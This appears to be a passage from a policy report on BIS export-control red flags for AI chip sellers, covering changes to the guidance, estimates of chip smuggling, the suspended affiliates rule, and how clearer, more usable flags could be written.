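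Asare and Wright (2004) found a similar effect in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*. They asked 69 auditors to plan an audit based on a real company that had fraudulently overstated its revenue. Auditors with a standard checklist of risk factors rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. In a separate part of the experiment, auditors who received a standard list of audit procedures designed less effective tests than those without one. Auditors who rated the risk higher were more willing to consult fraud specialists, but they didn't design more effective tests.

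One likely explanation is that a long list draws attention to the flags a buyer doesn't match. If a chip buyer has a hidden parent company and a freight forwarder's address, it hardly matters that it passes the other nine of BIS's eleven flags, but nine out of eleven sounds like a good score. People can also stop looking once they finish a checklist, and the email thread in the Thai case was not on the list.

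These studies apply only partly to chip sales. Auditors spend weeks inside a company and can draw on experience, while a new employee at a small distributor may have no idea what a suspicious order looks like. A list could help that person more than it helped the auditors. But a salesperson who wants to close a deal has more reason to be reassured by nine unmatched flags than an auditor who earns no commission. Both experiments also used very few companies, so they can't show how a checklist performs across thousands of customers.

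The experiments tested whether the lists improve judgment, but BIS's list has other uses. It gets a company's staff to ask every buyer the same questions, and compliance officers can cite it when they argue with the sales department. Measuring how accurately an auditor rated one company would not have captured either benefit.

### How often anyone uses the reports

If banks' suspicion reports are mostly noise, investigators should ignore most of them. Whether they do depends on how researchers count.

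The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies for a 2020 report on anti-money-laundering rules. It estimated that 72 percent of those staff had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act in their investigations between 2015 and 2018.

For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports. If that rate applied to all the reports, roughly one alert in 600 would have led to a follow-up.

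Both findings can be true, because an investigator can search the database and use a report without ever contacting the bank. The 4 percent figure therefore understates how useful the reports are, and the trade group that published it wants lighter rules. The GAO survey overstates their usefulness, because it counts an investigator who used three reports in four years as a user, even though nobody opened millions of others. In Europe, the police agency Europol estimated in 2017 that authorities investigated only about 10 percent of suspicious transaction reports further.

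Banks also rarely find out which of their reports helped. In a 2019 report on how agencies and banks share information, the GAO found that FinCEN and law-enforcement agencies gave banks feedback, but not regularly, and that banks wanted more. Without feedback, a bank can see how many alerts a rule produces but not how many of them led to a criminal, so it can't tell which flags work.

BIS said it had acted on a third of the export-control reports at first and about 13 percent later. Both shares are higher than the banks' 4 percent, though that figure counts contacts with the bank about a report rather than action on it. The difference suggests that a narrow alert with its own search code can produce more useful reports than general monitoring does. But the BIS figures concern Russia, where investigators had lists of wanted goods and known suppliers, so they don't show that banks could spot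 payments for AI chips equally well.

Chip sellers have even less feedback than banks. If a seller refuses an honest buyer, it may never learn of its mistake. If it ships servers that reach China unnoticed, the sale looks like a success, and the next customer with the same profile will seem safer than it is.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

A simpler test would be to see whether fewer chips reached China after BIS published its guidance. Nobody can measure the number well enough.

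Grunewald and Fist (2025) made a widely cited estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The top of the range is more than 20 times the bottom. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be about 27,000 chips, or fewer if the buyers paid black-market prices.

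Court cases can help check the low end of the range. In the Super Micro case, $510 million in servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the same price of $300,000 per eight-chip server, that is 1,700 servers, or 13,600 chips. If the allegation is right, one group moved more chips in a few weeks than the lowest estimate for everyone in all of 2024. That makes a figure near the bottom of the range hard to believe, at least for 2025.

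The top end is much less certain. At $300,000 a server, Megaspeed's $4.8 billion would have bought about 128,000 chips, nearly as many as the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Investigators are reportedly looking into whether Megaspeed diverted any. Their findings about this one company could greatly change a national estimate.

These ranges are too wide to show an effect from the May 2025 guidance. If the guidance had cut smuggling by a third, from 140,000 chips a year to about 93,000, both numbers would fall well within the original range. The estimates also depend partly on cases that reporters and investigators have uncovered, so stronger enforcement could make smuggling appear to rise.

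Even an exact count wouldn't isolate the guidance's effect, because other policies changed too. BIS dropped its worldwide licensing scheme on the day it issued the guidance, and opened a legal route to China for some H200s in January 2026. Chinese companies also had less need for smugglers when renting chips abroad was cheaper. Some buyers who failed one seller's checks will have bought from another, so the guidance could have worked perfectly at the first seller without changing the total.

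BIS would learn more by checking a random sample of past deliveries, including some to buyers who raised no flags, and comparing how often the flagged and unflagged servers were still where they should be. But if only one customer in 500 diverts chips, a random sample of 200 customers would probably include no diverters. BIS would need a far larger sample, or one weighted toward the biggest orders. Its inspectors would also have to switch the servers on.

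## Keeping up with changes to the guidance

A seller that screens a buyer carefully can still reach the wrong answer if its list of red flags is out of date. BIS has added to Supplement No. 3 four times since October 2023, and it suspended one of those additions after six weeks. It also publishes some guidance outside the supplement, including one release on a Sunday.

### How often BIS has changed Supplement No. 3

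BIS lists eight publications at the end of the supplement, all from the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules. The table shows which flags came with each. The matches for the four oldest are inferences based mainly on the flags' wording. Flags 13 and 14, for example, concern categories of military and satellite parts that BIS created in 2013 and 2014.

| Published | Flags added | Subject | Time since the previous change |
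|---|---|---|---|
| March 25, 1996 | 1–12 | General signs, such as a freight forwarder as the final destination | |
| May 9, 1997 | Apparently none | BIS renumbered the supplement | 13 months |
| April 16, 2013 | 13 and 14 | Parts for military goods | 16 years |
| May 13, 2014 | Apparently none | BIS extended flags 13 and 14 to satellite parts | 13 months |
| October 25, 2023 | 15–19 | Advanced chip plants and supercomputers | 9 years |
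| December 5, 2024 | 20–27 | Chipmaking equipment, license history, successors to listed companies | 13 months |
| January 15, 2025 | 28 | Cloud providers that help train AI models | 6 weeks |
| September 30, 2025 | 29 | Companies with owners on a restricted list | 8 months |

BIS wrote more than half of its 29 flags in 23 months, but most of the new ones are of little use to a server maker. The five flags in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) are mainly for companies that supply chip plants or make chips, as are several of the eight that BIS (2024) added.

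Flags 24 and 25 are exceptions. They cover a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, and a new customer that wants something the seller designed for a company BIS has since listed. For example, if an unfamiliar company orders the same unusual cooling layout that the Texas server maker once built for a customer BIS later listed, the listed customer may be buying under another name. The server maker can notice this only if it has kept its files on former customers.

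The oldest flags are still useful. A freight forwarder's address was suspicious in 1996 and still is. Dates, numbers and references to other rules become obsolete much sooner. Flag 19 concerns a foundry making a chip with more than 50 billion transistors for a Chinese company, but the foundry rule of January 2025 normally sets its limit at 30 billion. Although the two provisions have different purposes, a foundry that relied on flag 19 alone might see no problem with a 40-billion-transistor chip that BIS now presumes is controlled.

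### The wait for a list about AI chips

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022, but didn't publish its first list of red flags for sellers of these chips until May 13, 2025, about 31 months later. In the meantime, flags 17 and 18 covered customers involved with Chinese supercomputers, and flag 21 mentioned advanced computing items. But BIS hadn't told server makers to check a data center's power supply or a customer's earlier chip purchases.

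BIS based the list on real diversion schemes, so it had to find some first. A list written in late 2022 would have relied more on guesswork. However, some of the flags didn't depend on known cases. BIS issued the date-based Russia flags in May 2023 and could have adapted them for chip buyers right away, but it took another two years to do so.

FinCEN has issued guidance faster on Russia than on AI chips. It and BIS published their first Russia alert four months after the invasion of Ukraine, a second 11 months later, and the worldwide notice six months after that. Issuing a new document each time helps FinCEN move quickly because it doesn't have to amend a regulation. On AI chips, it has been slower than BIS. By mid-June 2026, 44 months after the first controls, it had published no alert with AI chips in the title.

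Chips change faster than either agency's guidance. Nvidia announced the B200 in March 2024 and the B300 in March 2025, both while sellers were waiting for a list. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) cited press reports that BIS would update the chip rules at least once a year, which would roughly match Nvidia's recent pace. Most red flags don't need updating that often, because a vacant office is as suspicious for a B300 order as for an H100 order. The main exception is the 10-megawatt threshold.

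### Flag 29 and part-owned companies

Suppose the Cypriot company behind the Lisbon buyer has five shareholders, one of them on the Entity List, and the buyer won't reveal how much that shareholder owns. The Texas seller's duties in this situation have changed twice since September 2025 and may change again in January 2027.

Before September 2025, BIS generally applied a listing only to the listed company, not to legally distinct companies it owned. The listed shareholder would have been a reason to ask questions, but its stake alone would not have created a license requirement.

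On September 30, 2025, BIS published the "affiliates rule", under which a foreign company owned 50 percent or more by listed parties faced the same license requirements as its owners. BIS based this on a Treasury Department sanctions rule that adds together the stakes of sanctioned owners. The affiliates rule came with Flag 29, which required a seller that couldn't find out a listed owner's percentage to get any license the owner's listing would require. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) points out that the flag also applied to owners with less than half of the company. The Texas seller would have had to find out the percentage, apply for a license or drop the sale.

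The rule lasted 41 days before it was suspended. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* (2025), exporters first heard about the suspension from the Treasury secretary, in a Fox Business interview on October 30. The White House followed with a one-sentence fact sheet on November 1. BIS (2025) published the formal suspension on November 12, effective November 10. A compliance team that read only BIS's publications would have kept working on the new requirement for almost two weeks after the interview.

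The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on November 5, extends it through January 10, 2027. Flag 29 is not in force in December 2026, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again. BIS did not consider the public comments it had received on the affiliates rule for this extension, but it promised to consider them in later rulemaking.

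Trade negotiations seem to explain this timetable better than evidence about smuggling does. BIS suspended the rule after the United States reached an agreement with China, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the same truce. The risk that a listed shareholder would divert chips presumably didn't change when the suspension began on November 10, 2025.

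The seller can't ignore that shareholder during the suspension. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains that the restrictions again generally apply only to listed parties, but that BIS still wants exporters to assess red flags when they deal with a listed company's unlisted subsidiary. A buyer that hides the size of a listed owner's stake may also be hiding its ultimate parent, and the seller has to identify that parent whether or not flag 29 applies.

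### A license requirement that seemed to disappear

The confusion over foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies lasted much longer. BIS had required a license for advanced chips going to these companies since November 17, 2023. In January 2025 it moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the section of the EAR that it was rewriting for the worldwide licensing scheme. When it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, sellers had to work out whether this also suspended the older requirement. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes uncertainty in the trade about this. BIS didn't resolve it until May 31, 2026.

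An anonymous memo seems to have prompted BIS to confirm the license requirement. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that the memo, titled "The floodgates have quietly opened", began circulating in Washington on May 29. It alleged that the administration had left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced chips. BIS issued the confirming guidance two days later, on a Sunday, and a spokesperson said the requirement remained in effect.

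Some officials apparently weren't so sure. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, describes a week of argument inside the administration over whether its policy had accidentally opened a gap and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. Chinese companies had set up subsidiaries in both countries, and some buyers and sellers reportedly acted as if these sales needed no license.

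BIS has the better legal argument. The requirement predates the scheme and was never removed from the regulations. The day BIS announced the pause, it also told chip sellers to check whether a customer had a parent company in China, which would have been a strange priority if sales to such customers no longer needed a license. In January 2026, BIS kept its presumption that it would deny licenses for shipments to Chinese companies outside China, which makes sense only if those shipments need a license.

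BIS still deserves much of the blame, because a sentence in the May 2025 announcement could have prevented the problem. A seller that misread the pause in June 2025 can point out that some government officials later read it the same way. The excuse is weaker for a sale in February 2026, after BIS published the January policy. Even a good excuse would probably only reduce the penalty.

A firm that finds such a sale in its records has to decide whether to report itself. Crowell & Moring advises companies to consider voluntary disclosure. Greenberg Traurig notes that BIS's guidance specifically mentions the disclosure procedure, which may mean BIS plans to look more closely at past sales.

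### What speed costs

The May 31 guidance shows why an agency might want to publish quickly. BIS responded to the memo in two days, and it could do so without public comment because it was describing an existing requirement.

The announcement of May 2025 was also quick, but it caused a year of confusion. Two days before firms had to start complying with most of the regulation, BIS told them in a press release that it would not enforce it, although the regulation was still legally in effect. BIS also released two versions of the text. In the web version, Commerce "announced" that it was rescinding the scheme, but in the PDF it had "initiated" the rescission.

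Senator Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in November 2025 whether the press release was a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If so, Commerce should have sent it to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress a special procedure for overturning new rules. Commerce replied that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), when the policy was a year old. It concluded that the policy was a rule because it applied to everyone under the scheme, took effect immediately and changed what firms had to do in practice.

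GAO relied partly on its earlier decisions about Federal Reserve letters telling banks what its supervisors expected. It had found that those letters were rules because they influenced how banks ran their businesses. Someone could make a similar argument about BIS's red-flag list for chip sellers, since BIS tells companies that they "should take" seven due-diligence actions. GAO wasn't asked about the list, but if it agreed with that argument, BIS would have to send such lists to Congress, though it wouldn't have to seek public comment first.

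Formal rules have been slow to arrive in this area. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule for review that would replace parts of the licensing scheme, but withdrew it in mid-March, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026). BIS formally removed most of the scheme in November, 18 months after the press release.

That 18-month delay probably had more to do with disagreement inside the government than with the time it takes to issue a rule. BIS doesn't have to ask for public comment before it issues a rule, and it didn't do so for the new flags of October 2023 or for either suspension of flag 29. It issued the first suspension less than two weeks after the television interview, so it can evidently issue a binding rule about as fast as guidance when officials agree on what they want.

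### Rules in other countries

A server can require permission from more than one government. Flag 22 covers items that require a license from BIS "or another jurisdiction", so American firms have reason to care about foreign permits too. If the Texas seller doubts whether a customer obtained a required Malaysian permit, it should resolve that doubt before it repairs the customer's servers.

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. Under the catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act, a company must also give at least 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item that it knows or suspects someone will misuse. The Johor company would therefore have to deal with two governments if it wanted to move some of its servers to Thailand.

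A Singapore minister told parliament in February 2025 that the country isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it would act against companies that use deception to get around them. The charges against the three men accused of deceiving server suppliers fit that policy, because they are for fraud and not for breaking US chip rules.

In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to the list of companies that Taiwanese exporters need a permit to supply. The European Union added some advanced computing chips to its common list of dual-use goods in 2025, so a company sending servers from Portugal to China may need permission from the Portuguese authorities as well as from BIS. The United Kingdom extended its military end-use control to China in 2022. Under that control, it can require a license even for goods that aren't on its list.

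These rules determine when an exporter needs permission, which is a separate matter from how to recognize a suspicious chip buyer. A firm should ask each authority, or a local lawyer, whether the authority has also published warning signs for AI chips. An agency may publish them in a circular or on a web page without changing its regulations, as BIS did in May 2025.

### A routine for dating, versioning and rescreening

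A firm's compliance officer needs to read the Federal Register, BIS's website and the trade news as well as Supplement No. 3. An officer who checked only the supplement would have missed the May 2025 list for chip sellers, the January 2026 rule in which BIS relaxed its licensing policy for H200-class chips going to China, and the May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries.

The Federal Register's public-inspection page is especially useful because rules appear there before publication. Firms could read the November 2026 rule there three days early. BIS's website also covers changes for particular countries, such as the easing of controls for the United Arab Emirates that BIS announced in July 2026.

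The firm should keep a register with one line for each rule or guidance document. Each line needs the publication date, the date it took effect, any deadline or expiry date, and whether BIS is enforcing it, has suspended it or has removed it. "In the regulations" and "in force" need separate columns, because the worldwide licensing scheme was in the regulations for 18 months while BIS wasn't enforcing it. In December 2026, the register of a firm in the AI chip trade would include these dates:

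| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| About December 19, 2026 | A 30-day grace period ends for some shipments that were already on their way when the November rule took effect |
| December 31, 2026 | Last day for BIS to receive applications from chip designers that want approved status |
| January 10, 2027 | The suspension of the affiliates rule and flag 29 ends, unless BIS extends it |
| January 11–12, 2027 | BIS holds its annual update conference |
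| January 19, 2027 | Comments on the November rule are due |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold need a license to continue |

These dates can change. In April, BIS (2026) extended an earlier deadline to December 31. Whoever keeps the register should check each date again a week before it arrives.

Relying on saved copies is risky. One copy of Supplement No. 3 from BIS's own website is labeled "This version is the current regulation" and marked as last updated on November 1, 2024. Anyone who saved it that month and trusted the label later would be missing ten flags. A copy from early 2026 includes a note that the suspension of flag 29 ends on November 9, 2026, so a reader in December would wrongly conclude that the flag was back in force.

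For this reason, each screening file should include a copy of the guidance the reviewer used, with the date. If investigators ask in 2029 about the Lisbon order, the seller will need to show what guidance BIS had published when the seller made its decision. Without the old text, people may judge the decision by flags that BIS added later.

A rule change can also affect customers the seller has already cleared, and the work of rechecking them depends on what the seller recorded the first time. Suppose the Texas seller had 600 active customers when BIS issued its guidance on May 31, and its database listed each customer's ultimate parent, if known, the parent's headquarters location, and the name and percentage stake of every known owner. The seller could have searched for customers whose parent was unknown or was headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. If the search found 40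 customers and each took two hours to review, the review would have taken 80 hours. If the database had contained only the word "cleared", staff would have had to spend 1,200 hours reviewing all 600.

The seller should work through the affected customers in this order:

1. Hold orders that haven't shipped. The seller can still prevent a violation on these, and a few days' delay costs little.
2. Check requests for repairs, upgrades and spare parts, which flag 22 covers.
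3. Review past sales. After the May 2026 guidance, the riskiest ones were those since May 2025, when a seller might have relied on the pause. The requirement itself dates from November 2023, so a full review has to go back that far.
4. Tell distributors and foreign offices about the change, and find out which of their orders it affects.

Sellers also need to rescreen customers when BIS has changed nothing, because a customer's ownership can change. For example, a Chinese company could buy a startup in Lisbon. The seller should check ownership again before each large order and at least once a year for customers with a service contract. It can also require customers by contract to report a change of ultimate parent within a set number of days.

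While flag 29 is suspended, the seller could stop collecting ownership percentages, which would save some work. But customers can take weeks to answer questions about ownership, and BIS extended the last suspension only days before it was due to end. If the seller does collect the percentages and learns that a listed company owns 60 percent of a customer, it has a red flag to deal with even during the suspension. Deliberately avoiding the question would probably be worse, because that is self-blinding. January 10 is a Sunday, so a seller that has already asked could search its database on Monday morning for customers with a listed owner and an unknown percentage, and hold their orders before anything ships.

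## Writing a red flag that firms can act on

BIS has written its red flags in very different styles. One from 1996 is a single short sentence about a customer with "little or no business background". Flag 19, which BIS added in 2023 for chip foundries, sets numerical and technical conditions and comes with a note on how to count transistors. An official drafting a flag for AI chip sellers has to decide which style to follow.

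The business-background flag leaves almost everything to the seller's judgment. BIS doesn't say whether "background" means years since registration, past sales or the founders' careers. If the people behind the Lisbon company had spent ten years at a telecoms firm, careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether the flag applied. Flag 19 leaves less room for disagreement, because two engineers applying it to the same chip should get nearly the same number.

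### Counting transistors under flag 19

Flag 19 covers products made in an advanced chip plant for a company headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. It applies only if the foundry knows that the product will contain both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in most leading AI chips. BIS later explained that it wanted foundries to be able to spot a likely controlled chip whatever the customer claimed about its performance.

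BIS gives foundries two ways to count:

1. Multiply the transistor density of the manufacturing process by the area of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit. The result may be far too high, but if it is below the threshold, the foundry can stop there.
2. In close cases, run standard design software on the customer's layout file to estimate the actual number.

Nvidia's A100 has a die of 826 square millimeters. TSMC makes it on a 7-nanometer process with a published density of about 91 million transistors per square millimeter, so the first method gives about 75 billion transistors. Nvidia puts the actual count at 54 billion, which is lower because real chips have areas less tightly packed. The table shows what a foundry would find if a Chinese company ordered a similar chip, and adds two other designs.

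| Chip | Die area (mm²) | Density × area | Actual count | HBM | Does flag 19 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Nvidia's A100 | 826 | 75 billion | 54 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothetical 7-nanometer chip, packed as loosely as the A100 | 600 | 55 billion | 39 billion | Yes | Only until the foundry uses the second method |
| Like Nvidia's L40S | 609 | 84 billion | 76 billion | No | No |

The foundry may be unable to clear the hypothetical chip because its contract can forbid it from analyzing the customer's design file, a problem BIS acknowledged in January 2025. The flag could also miss a Chinese company's order for a chip like Nvidia's L40S, which uses ordinary graphics memory but has needed a license for sale to China since late 2023.

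BIS also concluded that the 50-billion-transistor threshold was too high. Some chips with fewer transistors are powerful enough to need a license, but flag 19 didn't cover them. A customer could order a chip just under the threshold and hire a packaging company to build it into a more powerful product. Under BIS's note, a foundry also doesn't have to count chiplets (small dies that share a package) made by another company. A designer could therefore split a 60-billion-transistor product evenly between two foundries, and each would count only 30 billion.

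In its January 2025 foundry rule, BIS switched to counting the transistors in the finished package, set the usual limit at 30 billion, and kept only the first counting method. On the 7-nanometer process, a foundry that packages a single-die chip itself can clear any die smaller than about 330 square millimeters without opening the design file. But a loosely packed 400-square-millimeter chip counts as 36 billion transistors even if it has only 26 billion, so its designer has to find another way to overcome the presumption.

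BIS planned for this limit to rise as ordinary chips improve. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion for those in 2029 or later. BIS's explanation of the rule gives no figure for 2028, presumably because of a drafting mistake. Taken literally, it would return the limit to 30 billion for that year.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers would call flag 19's test a rule and the business-background test a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. The government does most of that work before anyone acts when it writes a rule, but leaves it to a court or agency to do afterwards when it writes a standard. Until then, people have to guess what the standard requires or pay a lawyer for a prediction. Rules cost more to write but less to follow and enforce,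 so Kaplow favors them for situations that come up often and resemble each other.

Suppose BIS needs 2,000 staff hours to make a vague flag precise, and the new version saves sellers an hour on each new customer. If sellers screen 10,000 new customers a year, they will save as many hours as BIS spent in less than three months, but if the flag comes up only 50 times a year, that will take 40 years.

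By this reasoning, BIS has been precise about some of the wrong things. Its flag about chip plants connected by a bridge or tunnel probably concerns a few dozen buildings, whereas nearly every seller of AI chips has to assess young companies. BIS could reply that a mistake about a chip plant is unusually serious. It could also say that no single number would suit the 1996 flag, which covers everything from lasers to pipe valves, but that wouldn't justify the vague flags of May 2025, which BIS wrote for one narrow group of products.

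BIS can also give an example when it can't set a number. Flag 13 describes an order for enough spare parts to service a hundred pieces of military or satellite equipment, from a country that has two or none. A seller asked for parts for 60 can see that the order is nearly as suspicious. Companies sometimes bring hard cases to BIS. After the October 2022 chip rules came out, a commenter asked whether they covered a factory that only planned to make advanced chips. BIS answered that such plans would raise a red flag, and added one to Supplement No. 3.

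The usual objection to a precise threshold is that people will aim just below it, often legally. Nvidia responded to the October 2022 limits by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower chip-to-chip connections. BIS found that chips its limits didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones, and it tightened the limits in October 2023.

A red flag can combine a numerical threshold with a standard that requires judgment, so that the threshold is harder to evade. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress has made it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. BIS could similarly tell sellers to add orders together if a customer seems to have divided them to stay under a threshold. Sellers would then need to use judgment, but mostly for customers near the threshold.

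### What to publish and what to send privately

Smugglers can read BIS's guidance too, so any detail that helps a seller recognize a front company also shows the company's owner what to change.

Publishing a red flag gives less help to buyers evading export controls when the flag is expensive to avoid. Faking a data center with enough power is expensive, but the two Thai companies could easily have avoided the mistake that exposed them, copying a China-based associate on an email thread. BIS therefore loses little by publishing flags that are expensive to avoid, and it could send the others to sellers privately. It can no longer keep the email detail private, because prosecutors described it in the charges.

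A company name is also easy to change, which may be why BIS didn't publish its 2024 list of more than 600 parties still supplying Russia. But buyers on a private list can often guess that they are on it when a manufacturer suddenly refuses the kind of order it has always filled.

Private letters also leave competing firms with unequal legal risks. Carlson and Huneke, in *BIS Primes the Corporate Enforcement Engine*, expect investigators to first ask a recipient what it did after getting the letter. They think "We continued to ship" would probably be the wrong answer, even if the firm's reason was that the letter didn't formally impose a license requirement. A competitor that never got a letter doesn't face that question.

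BIS could keep part of its own checking secret and still give sellers all the information they need. The US Internal Revenue Service publishes the tax rules but not the formula it uses to select returns for audit. BIS could likewise publish a threshold for sellers and inspect some deliveries just below it, without disclosing how it chooses them.

### The parts of a usable flag

A seller can apply a red flag fairly consistently if BIS supplies six things. Even flag 19 has only four of them.

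| Part | Business-background flag | Flag 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Observable fact | "Little or no business background" | Transistors, HBM and the customer's headquarters |
| Where to find it | Not given | Process density and die area, or the design file |
| Threshold | None | More than 50 billion transistors |
| Innocent explanations | None | None |
| What clears it | Only the general advice to inquire | A finding that the product is outside the controlled categories |
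| Review date | None | None |

A review date would have been useful for flag 19, since BIS had found its threshold inadequate within 15 months.

The May 2025 flag about "little to no presence online" and mismatched language versions of a website would benefit from the same treatment. A more usable version might look like this:

- **Fact:** The seller can't find an independent web page, at least 12 months old, that describes the customer's business. The flag also applies if the customer's website names an owner, office or major client in one language but not in another.
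- **Where to look:** A search engine, trade publications, a web archive that keeps dated copies of pages, and a machine translation of each version of the site.
- **Threshold:** One page is enough, provided that neither the customer nor anyone it paid wrote it.
- **Innocent explanations:** The company is less than a year old, has changed its name, or works only for its parent company.
- **What clears it:** Two clients or suppliers confirm the customer's business, and the seller found their contact details itself. Audited accounts would also do. For a difference between languages, the seller needs documents that identify the missing party and explain the omission. A new website clears nothing.
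- **Review date:** One year after publication, or earlier if investigators find smugglers planting old-looking pages.

The Lisbon company registered five months ago, so it would almost certainly match. The seller would know that the company's age could innocently explain the match and would go straight to asking for references. The two-year-old Johor company would not match if a trade magazine reported on its data-center lease 14 months ago, however short its own website is. Under BIS's wording, a reviewer could defend either answer for each company.

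The rewrite has drawbacks, though. It no longer covers a customer with one old article and a very strange website, which a good salesperson would have noticed. Sellers should still investigate such a customer under the general guidance on "abnormal circumstances", but some won't. The new wording also flags nearly every company in its first year, including well-known startups that a reviewer might sensibly have let through. And a patient smuggler could avoid the flag fairly cheaply by starting a company, getting a local newspaper to write about it and waiting a year.

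The 12-month threshold is also a guess. Before publishing a threshold, BIS could test several on the files of known diverters and honest customers, and choose one with a tolerable false-alarm rate. Finally, the rewritten flag is several times as long as the original. If BIS expanded all eleven flags this way, a small distributor might not read them all.

BIS has already tried a more structured format with foundries. The January 2025 rule includes a form with questions about certain chip designers, such as whether a freight forwarder is the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag. The foundry sends the completed form to BIS with a quarterly report on what it sold to the designer.

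### Proposals for better guidance

Many industry complaints are about losing contact with BIS. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), half of the companies surveyed cited the lack of BIS technical advisory committee meetings. Companies had used these six committees to comment on rules and ask what they meant. BIS has reportedly stopped most of this work since 2025, except with the emerging technology committee. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* attributes the loss of contact partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

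CSIS's *Management Matters* argues that limiting contact with companies guarantees that BIS will fall behind on technology. Many products sell for only a few years, and the people who make them understand them best. A BIS official can't set a sensible threshold for chip density or data-center power without their help. Powers also proposes steps to keep the burden on firms manageable.

Companies may use the meetings to argue for flags that their own customers never match. BIS could reduce this risk by publishing what each company asked for. More meetings also wouldn't solve every problem. In February 2024, when BIS was more accessible, company and university officials were already telling it that they struggled to check foreign parties, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trade Group Presents Export Compliance, Enforcement Challenges to BIS* (2024).

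Another proposal is to protect firms that follow the guidance. A seller can complete every step BIS recommends and still not know whether it has done enough. In comments on the October 2022 rules, one company asked BIS to confirm that a set of checks covering public information, the product's capabilities, market data and end-use statements was reasonable. BIS confirmed that the same type of due diligence applied, but it didn't promise to protect firms that completed the checks.

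Full immunity would be a mistake, because smugglers would learn which documents to forge and sellers would have no reason to look further. BIS restricted a similar shortcut, the packaging route for foundries, to keep Chinese front companies from using it, as 이 reports. A guaranteed reduction in civil penalties would be safer, and a firm could lose it if any employee had information that contradicted the file. Carlson and Huneke advise companies to judge customers by consistent criteria because it makes their decisions easier to defend, and BIS could promise the reduction to firms that follow this advice.

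Firms have also asked for shared lists of suspect parties. One commenter on the October 2022 rules pointed out that a Chinese computing center can start below BIS's supercomputer threshold and quietly upgrade past it. Every supplier would then need to keep asking every center about its plans, so the commenter wanted BIS to publish a list of known supercomputer sites. BIS replied that it would keep adding such organizations to the Entity List and didn't expect suppliers to get a statement from every computer user in China.

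Adding a company to the Entity List takes longer than adding it to an informal list would, because agencies have to agree on each addition. But a company that BIS puts on an informal list could lose its suppliers on weak evidence, perhaps without learning why. If BIS did share such a list with chip sellers, it should at least give each entry an expiry date and let companies challenge their listing.

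BIS could instead publish more lists of firms it trusts. It named 33 approved chip designers in the foundry rule, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. Smugglers can't learn from these names whom BIS suspects, and BIS says that turning down an applicant doesn't create a new license requirement. The drawback is that new designers have to prove themselves while their established competitors don't.

Giving firms feedback on their reports would probably be the least expensive improvement. BIS could publish a yearly count of the tips that mentioned each red flag and the share that led to action. For foundries, it could start with the quarterly forms. BIS might object that the figures would show smugglers which flags work, but it could delay publication by a year and combine similar flags.

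CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that penalties are rising while official training and outreach have slowed, and that pending legislation could raise fines further. Higher fines would make sellers take red flags more seriously, but if the flags stay this vague, some sellers will respond by refusing honest startups.
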